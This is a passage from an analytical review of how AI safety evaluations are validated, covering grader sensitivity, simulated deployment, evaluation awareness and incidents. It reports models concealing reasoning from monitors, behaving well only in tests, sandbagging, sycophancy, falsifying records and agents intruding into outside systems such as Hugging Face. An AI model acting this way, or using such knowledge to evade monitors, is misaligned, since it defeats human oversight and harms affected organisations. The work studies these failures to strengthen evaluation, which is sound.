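It might seem that a poor grader could at least be trusted to compare two models. That holds only if it is equally good at catching both. Suppose the new model misbehaves twice as often as the old one but reveals less in its written reasoning (the numbers are invented):

| | True cases per 100,000 | Share the grader finds | Flagged per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
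| Old model, real traffic | 10 | 80% | 8 |
| New model, simulation | 20 | 20% | 4 |
| New model, real traffic | 20 | 20% | 4 |

The developer forecasts that the behaviour will halve, and real traffic appears to confirm it, although the true rate has doubled.

This risk applies to OpenAI's misalignment graders because they read the model's chain of thought. One behaviour, fabricating facts, is defined as presenting something as true after indicating in the reasoning that it isn't. A model that stopped writing down its doubts would therefore get a lower fabrication score without becoming more honest.

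Less revealing reasoning may already affect comparisons between OpenAI's newest models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports that Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its reasoning. If the monitor caught 80% of Sol's misbehaviour and 40% of Astra's, the flags would halve even if both models misbehaved equally often. There are reasons to doubt that this explains the whole drop. OpenAI also found Astra better behaved in other tests, and its evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes largely from experiments in which researchers told it to. But the simulation alone can't distinguish better behaviour from less revealing reasoning.

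#### What a match does establish

When the forecast matches the measured rate, the simulation reproduces real use as far as the grader can detect. This is useful to know because simulated conversations could easily have produced different behaviour. The models also seem to recognise simulated conversations as tests about as rarely as real ones, as the next section explains. A clear mismatch is also informative. The calculator hacking result exposed a real fault in the simulation, because a grader that missed the same share of cases in simulated and real conversations could not have produced 1.7 in one and 35.2 in the other.

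The search for new kinds of misbehaviour has a similar limit. For GPT-5.4, the team predicted that traffic would contain no new kind of misalignment at a rate of about 3 per 100,000 or higher, and its audit found none. The team set this threshold by assuming that the audit would catch any new kind that appeared at least ten times in the sample. The only direct support for this assumption is a retrospective test in which the audit would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues call this limited evidence because it concerns one fairly common behaviour.

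To check the grader, someone has to label cases without relying on it. OpenAI did some of this for the monitor it used on internal coding work in the GPT-5.5 study. Staff labelled 21 real transcripts as seriously misaligned, and the monitor flagged them as such 97.6% of the time over ten runs each. On 63 borderline transcripts it did so 69% of the time. OpenAI then removed each category of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions to test how it would rate kinds the instructions didn't cover. The monitor rated fewer than half of the serious cases correctly, though for 95% of them its rating was no more than one level too low. Human reviewers mainly read transcripts with the higher ratings, so they would have missed many of these cases.

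Tests like these give a better idea of a grader's sensitivity than any number of matching forecasts. But with only 21 serious transcripts, the one-sided 95% lower bound on the monitor's sensitivity would be 87% even if it had flagged all of them every time. The figure would also be too high if staff had found the transcripts with the help of a similar monitor. Reading a random sample of unflagged replies avoids this problem, but in the example where the grader misses 16 cases per 100,000, a sample of 10,000 would contain only one or two missed cases.

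#### When traffic and another evaluation disagree

Developers also use traffic to judge evaluations that don't forecast a rate. In August 2026, OpenAI tested updated models in long conversations with distressed, adversarial simulated users. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that the share of acceptable replies about self-harm was 0.901 for the new version of GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.967 for the model it was replacing. But an experiment with live users showed no increase in bad replies.

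The offline test may still have found a real problem. Its simulated users were deliberately difficult, and the new model may be worse in conversations that few live users have. The live experiment may also have missed some bad replies. OpenAI said it would keep monitoring and investigate the difference between the offline and live results. Deployment traffic is the better guide to how often users get a bad reply, but it can't show that the model handles the hardest conversations well unless it contains enough of them.

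### Public conversations in place of private ones

Researchers outside a company usually can't see its users' conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested whether a public collection of chats could be used instead. It used WildChat, a set of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's creators had offered people free access to older ChatGPT models in return for permission to publish the chats.

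Sheahan and Carroll took about 100,000 WildChat conversations, had five OpenAI models rewrite the final reply, and graded the replies for 19 behaviours. They then compared the rate of each behaviour with its rate in OpenAI's private traffic. The correlation was 0.65, and 95% of the estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues report that estimates from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private conversations. The WildChat estimates also correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, where guessing would score 50%.

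These results are decent given that the conversations are two to three years old and many are very short. About two thirds contain at most two user messages, and 3% consist only of a greeting. GPT-5.1 still showed calculator hacking in them at about the rate found in real use, although the older models that wrote the original replies did not have this fault. Outside researchers can therefore use public conversations to find faults specific to a new model.

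The estimates were much worse for behaviour connected with tools and longer tasks. Sheahan and Carroll put six of their categories in this group, including lying about tools and claiming to have finished work, and the errors there were about 37 times larger than in the other categories. That figure is hard to reconcile with the average error of 3.6 times that they report for all eight misalignment categories, which include these six. The two averages were probably calculated differently, and a few extreme misses may account for much of the larger one. Either way, someone auditing a coding agent shouldn't rely on WildChat. Even OpenAI's reference in this study came from ChatGPT, where people rarely use a model as an agent.

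Outside researchers usually can't read a model's chain of thought either. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error for misalignment rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, which makes sense because a grader can hardly detect the concealment without evidence of the uncertainty. The measured rates in real traffic still came from a grader that could read the reasoning, so this comparison is a partial exception to the shared-grader problem. It shows how much accuracy outsiders lose relative to OpenAI's grader, but doesn't show how much unsafe behaviour that grader misses.

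### When two evaluations agree

Sheahan and Carroll also compared models from OpenAI and three other companies, whose private traffic they could not use as a reference. They collected replies to 10,000 WildChat prompts from 15 models and asked GPT-5.4 Thinking whether each reply contained anything misaligned, without giving it a list of behaviours to look for. Then they compared the resulting ranking with published scores from Petri, the auditing tool that invents scenarios and plays the user. For the 11 models that appeared in both, the rank correlation was 0.973, and the two methods put 53 of the 55 possible pairs in the same order. (Some of the Petri scores had no model names attached, so Sheahan and Carroll inferred them from release dates.)

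Such close agreement is surprising because WildChat consists largely of everyday requests, while Petri's scenarios are meant to bring out dangerous behaviour such as deception and resistance to oversight. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations and say they don't know which is right. A model's behaviour in ordinary conversations may indicate how safe it is more broadly, including when the stakes are high. Or Petri's overall score may depend mostly on ordinary failures, such as making things up or refusing the wrong requests, so both methods would measure much the same general quality.

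Treutlein and colleagues found that average Petri scores exposed only one of their three planted saboteurs, which fits the second explanation. A ranking based on such averages would mainly reflect ordinary behaviour, not rare sabotage.

Some of the agreement could also come from release dates, because both sets of scores follow a similar trend over time. If each generation of models improves at many things at once, any two measures of quality will rank the models similarly, even if the measures have little else in common.

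Two evaluations can agree perfectly and still miss the same behaviour. Suppose one of the 11 models inserts a subtle flaw in one coding task out of a thousand. Few WildChat prompts would give it the opportunity, and Petri's judge might take the flaw for an honest mistake. Neither score would then change, so the correlation would stay at 0.973. The correlation depends only on the order of the scores, so it would also stay the same if both methods missed 90% of all misbehaviour.

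Agreement between methods is stronger evidence when they are likely to fail in different ways. WildChat and Petri use very different conversations, so odd prompts are unlikely to explain the result. But both rely on a language model to judge the transcripts, and the judges may miss the same things. Sheahan and Carroll worried that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models, so they repeated the WildChat ranking with another judge, o3, and only 5 of 105 pairs changed order. This makes it less likely that the ranking depends on a quirk of one judge, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and could share the bias.

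Adding planted models to the comparison would be one way to decide between the two explanations. These models should behave well in ordinary conversation and misbehave only rarely, when the stakes are high. If WildChat and Petri both ranked them among the safest models, the agreement between the two methods would mostly reflect ordinary failures. If only Petri ranked them low on safety, it would be detecting something WildChat misses, and its close agreement with WildChat on the original 11 models would be little evidence of whether either method can find a saboteur.

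## Checking whether a model behaves the same when tested and when used

An evaluation before release can judge only what a model does during the test. Even a grader that never made a mistake would miss a model that sabotages real work but behaves well whenever it suspects a test. An audit's sensitivity to models that are unsafe in real use is therefore roughly the product of two rates:

$$\text{sensitivity} = P(\text{misbehaves in test}) \times P(\text{flagged} \mid \text{misbehaves in test})$$

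Games with planted models mostly measure the second rate, because researchers usually check beforehand that the models misbehave on test tasks. Suppose an audit flags 90% of the saboteurs that act during it, but half of real saboteurs hold back (the numbers are invented). The audit's sensitivity is then 45%. For the reader in the introduction who began with a 10% suspicion, a clean audit would lower it to about 6%, rather than the 1% it would reach if every saboteur acted during the audit.

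### Recognising a test, mentioning it and acting on it

The term *evaluation awareness* covers several things that researchers measure in different ways:

- *Recognition* is the ability to tell a test from real use, for instance when someone shows the model a transcript and asks.
- *Stated awareness* is an unprompted remark, in the model's reasoning or reply, that it may be in a test.
- *Behavioural change* is acting differently because of signs of a test.

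Only a change in behaviour between testing and real use biases an evaluation directly. A model could recognise every test and still act the same way in both. Recognition matters because it makes such a change possible, and a model's statements that it is being tested matter because they are a visible, though unreliable, sign of recognition. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* warns that monitoring a model's output will systematically miss any awareness that the model acts on without mentioning.

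Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared signs of evaluation awareness in six open-weight models' replies with signs of it in their internal activity. They built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair told the model it was talking to a real user, and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. At each model's best layer, the probe separated WildChat messages from prompts in MASK, the honesty benchmark, with an AUROC above 0.7 (guessing gives 0.5). Yet a judge found no stated awareness of being evaluated in at least 93.9% of each model's replies to MASK prompts. The probe also barely predicted which replies would state such awareness. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and in four of the six models it was no higher than for a random direction.

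The probe may have partly detected differences in topic and style, since WildChat messages and MASK prompts look quite different. But the study shows that when a model doesn't mention being tested, an evaluator can't treat that as evidence that it hasn't recognised the test.

A test can also mislead even when the model is unaware that it is being tested. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that a model's answer about what it would do in a described scenario is unlikely to represent what it does as an agent, where it has different inputs and a much wider choice of actions.

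### Real conversations, simulated ones and traditional tests

Williams and colleagues measured recognition, stated awareness and *metagaming*, which is reasoning about the oversight process. GPT-5.2 produced all the transcripts. They measured recognition by having a separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each transcript and classify it as real traffic or an evaluation. Other copies searched the written reasoning for metagaming and for statements that the model was in an alignment test.

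| Source of transcripts | Classified as an evaluation | Stated awareness | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT traffic | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| Four capability tests | 98.9–100% | 0% | 0.84–29.06% |

The measures don't track each other. The detector recognised all the reward-hacking tests. GPT-5.2 reasoned about oversight in three quarters of the runs, but stated that it was in an alignment test in only about one in eighty. An evaluator who checked only for explicit statements would have thought these tests fairly convincing.

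The detector mostly relied on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Its mistakes on real traffic came largely from users who were informally testing the model or wanted help with school assignments. Simulated conversations avoid most of these cues because everything before the final reply comes from a real conversation.

The similar detection rates are good evidence that the simulation looks realistic to GPT-5.2, but they don't prove that the two kinds of conversation are indistinguishable. The detector classified transcripts by whether they looked like tests, not by whether OpenAI had regenerated the last reply. A detector trained to identify regenerated replies might do better. The other two measures also differ slightly. The stated-awareness rates correspond to roughly 54 real transcripts and 21 simulated ones out of about 300,000 each,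 a larger difference than chance would normally explain. This difference is tiny compared with the gap between either rate and the rate in the tests for scheming, but it suggests that the simulation doesn't quite match real use.

These measurements also don't show whether awareness changed what GPT-5.2 did. The closest evidence is that graders more often judged that stated awareness and metagaming had affected the model's decisions in alignment tests than in simulated conversations. The graders were judging what the model wrote, so their judgements have the same weakness as other labels based on the chain of thought.

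### Simulating the tools an agent uses

The ChatGPT simulation regenerates a single reply, but a coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task. The results of those calls depend on files, servers and other things outside the conversation, and evaluators usually can't recreate all of these as they were. They also can't safely run an unreleased model on live systems, because it might cause the damage they are trying to forecast.

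OpenAI's solution is to have another language model invent the tool results. Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff, and gave the simulating model four aids:

- The original run, so that it can repeat the recorded result when the new model makes the same call, including temporary failures of a service.
- A copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it can run commands that don't need the network.
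- A searchable collection of tool calls and results from other conversations.
- Read-only access to network services.

In the realism test, a *differentiator* (GPT-5.4 with instructions for the task) saw two continuations of the same opening, one real and one simulated, in random order, and had to pick the real one. Without the four aids, it picked the simulated continuation in 11.6% of pairs. With all four, it did so in 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Each aid seemed to help on its own, and their benefits seemed to add up.

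This test is demanding in one respect, because a model doing a task sees only one version and can't compare it with the real thing. It is less demanding in others, partly because the same model, GPT-5.4, both invented the tool results and judged them, so it may have missed patterns typical of its own output. The team also used agents to improve the instructions for both roles over eight rounds, so a new differentiator might find flaws that this one missed.

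The average may hide a more serious problem. Williams and colleagues point out that the original run is less useful when the new model takes a very different path. This is likely when a model does something new and unsafe, such as looking for credentials that the previous model never touched. The simulator then has to make up more of its responses just when realism matters most. Reporting the differentiator's results separately for runs that depart from the original would help, since most of the 120,000 tasks were presumably routine.

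### Ordinary tasks and sabotage tests

A model can recognise a test from its *environment*, such as an implausible tool result, or from the *task* itself. Souly and colleagues separated these two cues in the AISI audit described in the introduction. They noticed that the standard version of Petri often gave models suspiciously convenient tools and fake-looking results, so they studied how the coding tool Claude Code structures its requests and built a version of Petri that imitates it.

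The real transcripts came from AISI staff using Claude Code. A language model summarised the tasks in those transcripts, and the researchers ran the same tasks in the simulation. Any difference between the real and simulated transcripts should therefore come mainly from the environment. The researchers then ran the sabotage tests in the same simulation, which changed the task but kept the environment.

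Three Claude models were asked which of two transcripts was more likely to come from an evaluation. On ordinary tasks, most did slightly worse than guessing, and the best, the pre-release Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. But the models could still tell sabotage tests from real use, often explaining that the test situations were more sensitive and higher-stakes than the real work. Souly and colleagues conclude that, for these models, their simulation mostly removed the clues in the environment but not those in the task. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* similarly found that evaluation awareness depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario was.

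All the real transcripts came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, but each model judged simulated transcripts that it had produced itself. Opus 4.5's judgments may therefore partly reflect differences between the two models' styles.

It is unclear how much it matters if a model recognises the sabotage tests. Souly and colleagues argue that if real use included the same tasks, the model would be just as suspicious there, so the test would still represent real use fairly well. A model that refuses to weaken a safety monitor because the request looks like a test would presumably also refuse a real request that looked the same. This is a good argument, but it depends on models rarely doing such work. If a company started using the model for safety research every day, these tasks would no longer suggest a test, and the earlier result might no longer apply.

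In the sabotage tests, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 26.5% of cases without reasoning and 36.3% with it, compared with 12.7% and 17.1% for Opus 4.5. The models often raised the possibility and later reasoned confidently as though the situation were real, so a mention doesn't mean that the model was convinced. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the researchers couldn't see its reasoning.

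These figures also depend on which attempts are counted. Petri's auditor can rewind a conversation and try another approach, and often does so after the model voices suspicion. Counting only the final attempt would leave out many attempts in which the model voiced suspicion, so Souly and colleagues also reported averages over all attempts.

### Why good behaviour in tests fits more than one model

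Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, gives a formal argument that tests of behaviour alone can't establish how a model will behave elsewhere. It concerns a model's *policy*, the rule that determines how likely it is to take each action in each situation. The argument has three premises:

1. The evaluator observes the model in only a limited set of situations.
2. A policy can depend on any signal that is correlated with being in a test, such as the wording of the system prompt. The model doesn't have to understand what the signal means.
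3. At least two policies act identically in every tested situation and differently in some others.

Let *h* be a possible test transcript, made up of the evaluator's messages *o* and the model's actions *a*, and let *z* be the signal. Under a policy π, the probability of the transcript is

$$P(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid \text{test}) \prod_i P(o_i \mid h_{i-1})\, \pi(a_i \mid h_{i-1}, o_i, z)$$

where $h_{i-1}$ is the conversation so far. Only the last factor depends on the model. If two policies agree on that factor throughout the test, they give every possible transcript the same probability. No way of scoring the transcripts can then distinguish them, and repeating the same test won't help.

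The reasoning is valid, but the conclusion depends mainly on the third premise. Any limited set of tests leaves some situations unexamined, so the conclusion would hold even for a model that knew nothing about testing. The second premise makes the problem harder to fix. An evaluator could normally add more of the requests that users make, but a model that responds to signs of a test may answer the same request differently in real use.

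Santos-Grueiro simulated two agents crossing a grid that contains lava. Guardrails are always present in the tests but only half the time in use. One agent always tries to avoid the lava, while the other takes a risky shortcut when it sees few guardrails. In 100,000 test runs each, the cautious agent failed 0.009% of the time and the other failed 0.008% of the time. In use, their failure rates were 0.024% and 48.4%, respectively.

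He also trained a small Llama model to output one label when the system prompt indicated an evaluation and another when it indicated deployment. The model was always correct on new requests when the system prompt was worded as in training. When he paraphrased the system prompts, it gave the correct label in only 15.9% of cases and neither label in two thirds. A language model can therefore have such a policy, but an evaluator could have exposed this one by rewording the system prompt. Kane and colleagues' planted models, which misbehave only when told that nobody will review their replies, are a more realistic example.

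#### What tests still rule out

Tests are still useful under Santos-Grueiro's theorem. Passing a test rules out every policy that would have misbehaved in it, and passing a varied set of tests rules out many more. The remaining policies either are safe or behave well in every test but badly elsewhere. The theorem shows that policies of the second kind exist, but it gives no reason to think that a particular model has one. Whether it does depends on how the model was trained and how easily it can recognise the tests.

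Making tests harder to recognise weakens the second premise. Santos-Grueiro derives a limit on how much behaviour can differ:

$$V \leq \sqrt{2I}$$

*V* is the largest possible difference between test and use in how often the model takes any kind of action. *I* measures how much the model's inputs reveal about whether it is being tested or used. If they reveal nothing, *I* is zero and the model's behaviour can't differ between the two.

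For example, suppose the only clue is right 51% of the time. *I* is then about 0.0002 nats, so any kind of action can be at most 2 percentage points more common in real use than in the test. If the clue is right 62% of the time, the limit is about 24 points. If the clue is always right, the formula gives no useful limit.

This supports the effort that OpenAI and AISI put into realism, with two reservations. First, a gap of 2 percentage points is large for rare behaviour. A model could sabotage one real task in a thousand, and none in tests, and still be well within that gap. Second, the formula needs a measure of everything the inputs reveal, but a realism test measures only what one detector found. AISI's 62% therefore can't be used in the formula as an upper limit, because a better detector might be right more often.

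### Experiments that change a model's awareness

Researchers can test for behavioural change more directly by making a model less aware that it is being tested and seeing whether it behaves worse. They mostly do this with activation steering, adding or subtracting an activation pattern associated with being tested.

Testing whether steering makes a model act as it does in deployment requires a model whose deployment behaviour is already known. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed*, researchers trained a model to add type hints, which are harmless annotations, to its Python code during evaluations but not in deployment. Steering made it write code during evaluations as it would in deployment. This shows that steering can work when researchers have deliberately trained the difference into the model, but it is uncertain whether it works equally well on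 differences that arise in ordinary training.

The best-known result for an ordinary model concerns Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an experiment in which researchers suppressed internal features that had become stronger during alignment training, such as one for fake or suspicious content. The model then said much less often that it was being tested, and its misaligned behaviour increased. This suggests that the tests without suppression were too favourable. But suspicion of fake content is also useful in deployment, where it can stop a model from going along with a scam, so the model with suppressed features may behave worse than the one customers get.

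*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that suppressing Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B's awareness of being tested hardly changed its self-preservation score, while steering it towards awareness lowered the score from 56.7% to 39.9%. The paper treats the first result as evidence that awareness was not distorting its measurements. However, words associated with awareness appeared in only 0.8% of the unsteered replies, so there may have been little awareness to suppress. The second result shows that this model can behave differently when it is more aware, which would matter if a later version recognised more tests.

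A simpler experiment is to tell the model that it is being tested. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values bias their answers, did this at the start of every prompt. Stated awareness of being tested rose and the measured bias fell sharply for almost all the models. *Value Leakage* infers that hidden awareness was unlikely to be driving the original bias, because if it had been, the announcement would have made no difference. The more worrying implication for auditors is that an obvious test can make the bias look smaller. Part of the effect may come from the announcement's wording, though, since telling the models that the prompt was designed to test their behaviour may have worked like an instruction to be careful.

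Awareness of being tested doesn't always make a model look safer. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that steering models towards this awareness made them carry out harmful tasks more often when the tasks were hypothetical. The size and direction of the effect depended on the model and the task, so an evaluator can't assume that the true rate of misbehaviour is higher than the measured rate.

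#### Different beliefs about what is being tested

The effect may also depend on what the model thinks the test is for. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (Zhuang and Aranguri, 2026) tested Qwen3-32B on 55 harmful requests, chosen because they often led it to mention testing, and collected 500 replies to each. The model refused 35% of the time when it didn't mention a test, 43% when it thought the user was testing its abilities, and 80% when it thought the user was testing its safety.

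These differences could partly reflect the requests, since a more blatant request might prompt both a refusal and a remark about safety testing. So Zhuang and Aranguri also inserted sentences about testing into reasoning that had contained none. The two types of sentence had different effects, with a gap in compliance of 21.9 percentage points for the main pair. But the paper is inconsistent about the direction. According to its results section, sentences about safety testing made the model comply more, but according to its discussion, they made it refuse more. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the type of awareness matters than of which type makes a model more cautious.

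A single figure for suppressed awareness can therefore be misleading. Suppose a model mentions ability testing in 15% of replies and safety testing in another 15%. If steering removes all the mentions of ability testing, stated awareness halves, but mentions of safety testing, the type most closely associated with refusal, are unchanged.

Deleting the remark doesn't necessarily help either. When Zhuang and Aranguri cut off Qwen's reasoning just before it mentioned a test and let it continue, it made the same type of remark again in 66% of the continuations. They note that earlier work on another model, Kimi K2.5, found that the remark itself changed the model's behaviour, so the remark's effect may vary between models.

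#### Interpreting a steering experiment

Steering can change more than a model's awareness of being tested. Zhuang and Aranguri cite one study in which the pattern for suppressing awareness overlapped with the pattern for the user's intentions, and another in which unrelated patterns worked as well as the one meant to suppress awareness. Strong steering can also damage a model. In Heidari and colleagues' experiments, some settings made Qwen3-32B return empty replies, which a careless grader might count as good behaviour.

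To guard against these problems, an evaluator can also steer with unrelated patterns of the same strength and check that the model still performs ordinary tasks well. The evaluator can first try the method on a model deliberately made to behave well only in tests, to see whether the method can reveal hidden misbehaviour.

| Result of suppressing awareness | Reasonable interpretation |
|---|---|
| Misbehaviour rises, but not with unrelated patterns | The original test probably made the model look too safe |
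| Misbehaviour rises equally with unrelated patterns | Steering may have changed something other than awareness |
| No change, and the model showed little awareness before | Little can be concluded |
| No change, although the method exposed similar planted models | Some evidence that awareness was not hiding this behaviour |

Even in the first case, the steered rate is useful mainly as a reason to distrust the original result and look for a more realistic test. It isn't an estimate of the rate in real use, because nobody will deploy the steered model.

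## Learning from incidents found after the evaluation

An *incident* is a confirmed case in which a model behaved unsafely without anyone planting the behaviour. It gives evaluators a positive case after the fact, which they can use to test an evaluation that ran earlier. This *retrospective check* has four steps:

1. Establish what the model did and under what conditions.
2. Find the earlier evaluations that could have given warning of it.
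3. Reread the transcripts of those evaluations, or rerun them on the same model.
4. Record a hit, a miss or no coverage for each one.

The Decoder reports that METR thinks an investigation should establish, among other things, which models took part, which safeguards were active and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

An evaluation can miss a behaviour because it didn't elicit it (the model had an opportunity and behaved well) or because nobody recognised the behaviour when it occurred, and these failures need different remedies.

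| What the evaluator finds | Record | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The model had no opportunity, or no test looked for the behaviour | No coverage | Add a test |
| The model had an opportunity but behaved well | Miss: not elicited | Change the conditions or run more tests |
| The behaviour occurred, but reviewers overlooked it or never read the transcript | Miss: not recognised | Improve the grader or read more |
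| A person or grader flagged the behaviour | Hit | Find out what happened next |

Evaluators can find behaviour they failed to recognise by rereading old transcripts, but explaining why an evaluation failed to elicit a behaviour usually means rerunning it under other conditions. The developer therefore has to keep the model available. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) had to examine the Hugging Face incident without querying the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access.

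### A sycophantic update to GPT-4o

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an incident that arose in deployment. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning too eager to please. It flattered users, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release.

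Three earlier checks could have given warning. OpenAI's standard test sets generally gave good results, but none of the tests it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy, so those results count as no coverage of it.

OpenAI had also given the update to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. This test used the real model in real conversations, so the sycophancy almost certainly occurred. OpenAI failed to recognise it because the comparison relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings, and people often like being flattered. The update had also added these ratings to the rewards used in training, so the test partly measured how well the model had learned to get them.

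Expert testers came closest to identifying the problem. Some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they didn't name sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway because users seemed to like it, and later called this the wrong decision. Scoring the testers' unease as a full hit would be generous, because they may have had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine, and a check that looks only at failures can't show how often that happened.

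### Warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion

The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face arose while OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model, without the safeguards it uses in its products. The benchmark, ExploitGym, scores whether a model can exploit a given weakness in software. It wasn't designed to score whether the model stays within its task, so it didn't cover the unsafe behaviour.

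OpenAI's staff and security monitoring did pick up warnings, as OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop it.
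- On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that someone had gained administrator access to a shared internal service. OpenAI took the service offline and added restrictions, then resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI connected them to the intrusion a week later, after Hugging Face had disclosed it publicly. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the problem as a failure both to notice warnings and to act on them. An evaluator should record these failures separately, because a more sensitive monitor would have made little difference on 27 June, when people had seen the alert and allowed the run to continue.

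OpenAI has also checked its newer safeguards retrospectively. It says its current monitor of models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. In preliminary experiments, a separate model that reviews what agents do would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested.

These hits are encouraging but weak evidence of how the safeguards would perform on the next incident. OpenAI expanded its monitoring after this incident, and it says hindsight improved its searches for this kind of behaviour. A fairer test would use incidents that weren't used to improve the monitor, along with ordinary runs to count false alarms.

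The incident also shows how strongly elicitation depends on the setup. OpenAI later built an evaluation of how often models attack infrastructure outside their task. Early results suggest that the software and system prompt used in its coding product can cut the rate by more than 99%. If the original rate were 5% (an invented figure), 1,000 runs would produce about 50 cases in the research setup and fewer than one in the product setup. An evaluator who used only the product setup would probably find nothing. That result would be reassuring about customers' use but not about OpenAI's own research.

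The choice of tasks mattered too. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and some may have been impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Removing them would have made the benchmark a better measure of hacking ability, but might also have hidden what agents do when they can't succeed honestly.

### Anthropic's unread transcripts

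The three Anthropic incidents mentioned in the introduction also arose in testing. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), they came from six of the 141,006 runs the company reviewed. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but an outside partner's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake.

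The evaluations had therefore elicited unauthorised access to real systems, and the evidence had been saved. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that, although the company monitored some high-risk evaluations, it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. A random sample of 1% would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six runs, and a sample of 10% would have had about a 47% chance, so at either rate even a perfect grader would probably have missed them all.

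The search that found these incidents was incomplete. In a later assessment, Anthropic said it had relied on AI agents to find the relevant transcripts, partly because it wanted to disclose quickly. The agents missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Anthropic came across these in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth incident among them, from January 2026.

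It then searched much more widely. A Japanese news report, Mynavi News' *Anthropic、AIモデル「Claude」による4件目の不正アクセスを発表* (2026), puts the total at about 481 million transcripts and says the search found the four known cases again but no new ones. SecurityWeek says more narrowly that the search found no further cases "of comparable or greater severity", so there may have been less serious ones.

If the cases were independent, finding all four known cases would put a one-sided 95% lower bound of 47% on the search's sensitivity. That bound is generous, because all four cases came from the same partner's evaluations and Anthropic already knew about them. The large number of transcripts doesn't raise it.

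### Finding natural cases in logs

Evaluators can learn from an agent's logs before something goes badly wrong. A log records the agent's instructions, actions and outputs, while a benchmark often reports only whether the agent passed. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) read hundreds of logs from agent benchmarks and compared their findings with reports by safety organisations.

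Examples include customer service agents that refunded or charged more than double the correct amount, and cybersecurity agents that found the answers to challenges in online blogs. OpenAI's o3 considered underperforming on a capability test before it answered honestly. A score based only on the final answer could not distinguish that run from one in which o3 never considered underperforming.

For a rare and obvious event, such as an agent deleting a database, Kirgis and colleagues recommend designing the search to miss as little as possible, because people can easily discard the false alarms. That advice works less well for sabotage, where people often can't agree on which flags are false alarms.

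Logs with confirmed cases can form a reusable dataset, such as METR's MALT, which collects naturally occurring cases that people have reviewed. Unlike a single famous incident, this kind of dataset can draw cases from many models and tasks, so they are closer to being independent, and it can include clean transcripts from the same tasks to measure false alarms. It should state how its creators found each case, because a grader will tend to score too well on cases that a similar grader found.

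### Why known incidents give a biased sample

Incidents become known only when somebody notices them, and some kinds of misbehaviour are much easier to notice than others. The agents in the Hugging Face incident were conspicuous because they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in a few days and attacked a company that discovered the intrusion itself. An agent that quietly introduced one flaw into code might never appear in a list of incidents.

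Suppose there are 100 unsafe cases, half conspicuous and half concealed. An evaluation finds 90% of the conspicuous cases and 20% of the concealed ones, so its true sensitivity is 55%. But people have learned of only 40 conspicuous cases and 10 concealed ones. If the evaluation finds the same shares of these, it will catch 38 of the 50 and appear to have a sensitivity of 76%.

METR had a similar problem when it used language models to search transcripts for agents that had falsified records of their own actions. The models found 96 instances but missed several others, including one by the agent that had started the main message board. METR thinks they missed these mostly because the falsification was complex and took place in the background. It therefore expects the true number to be somewhat higher.

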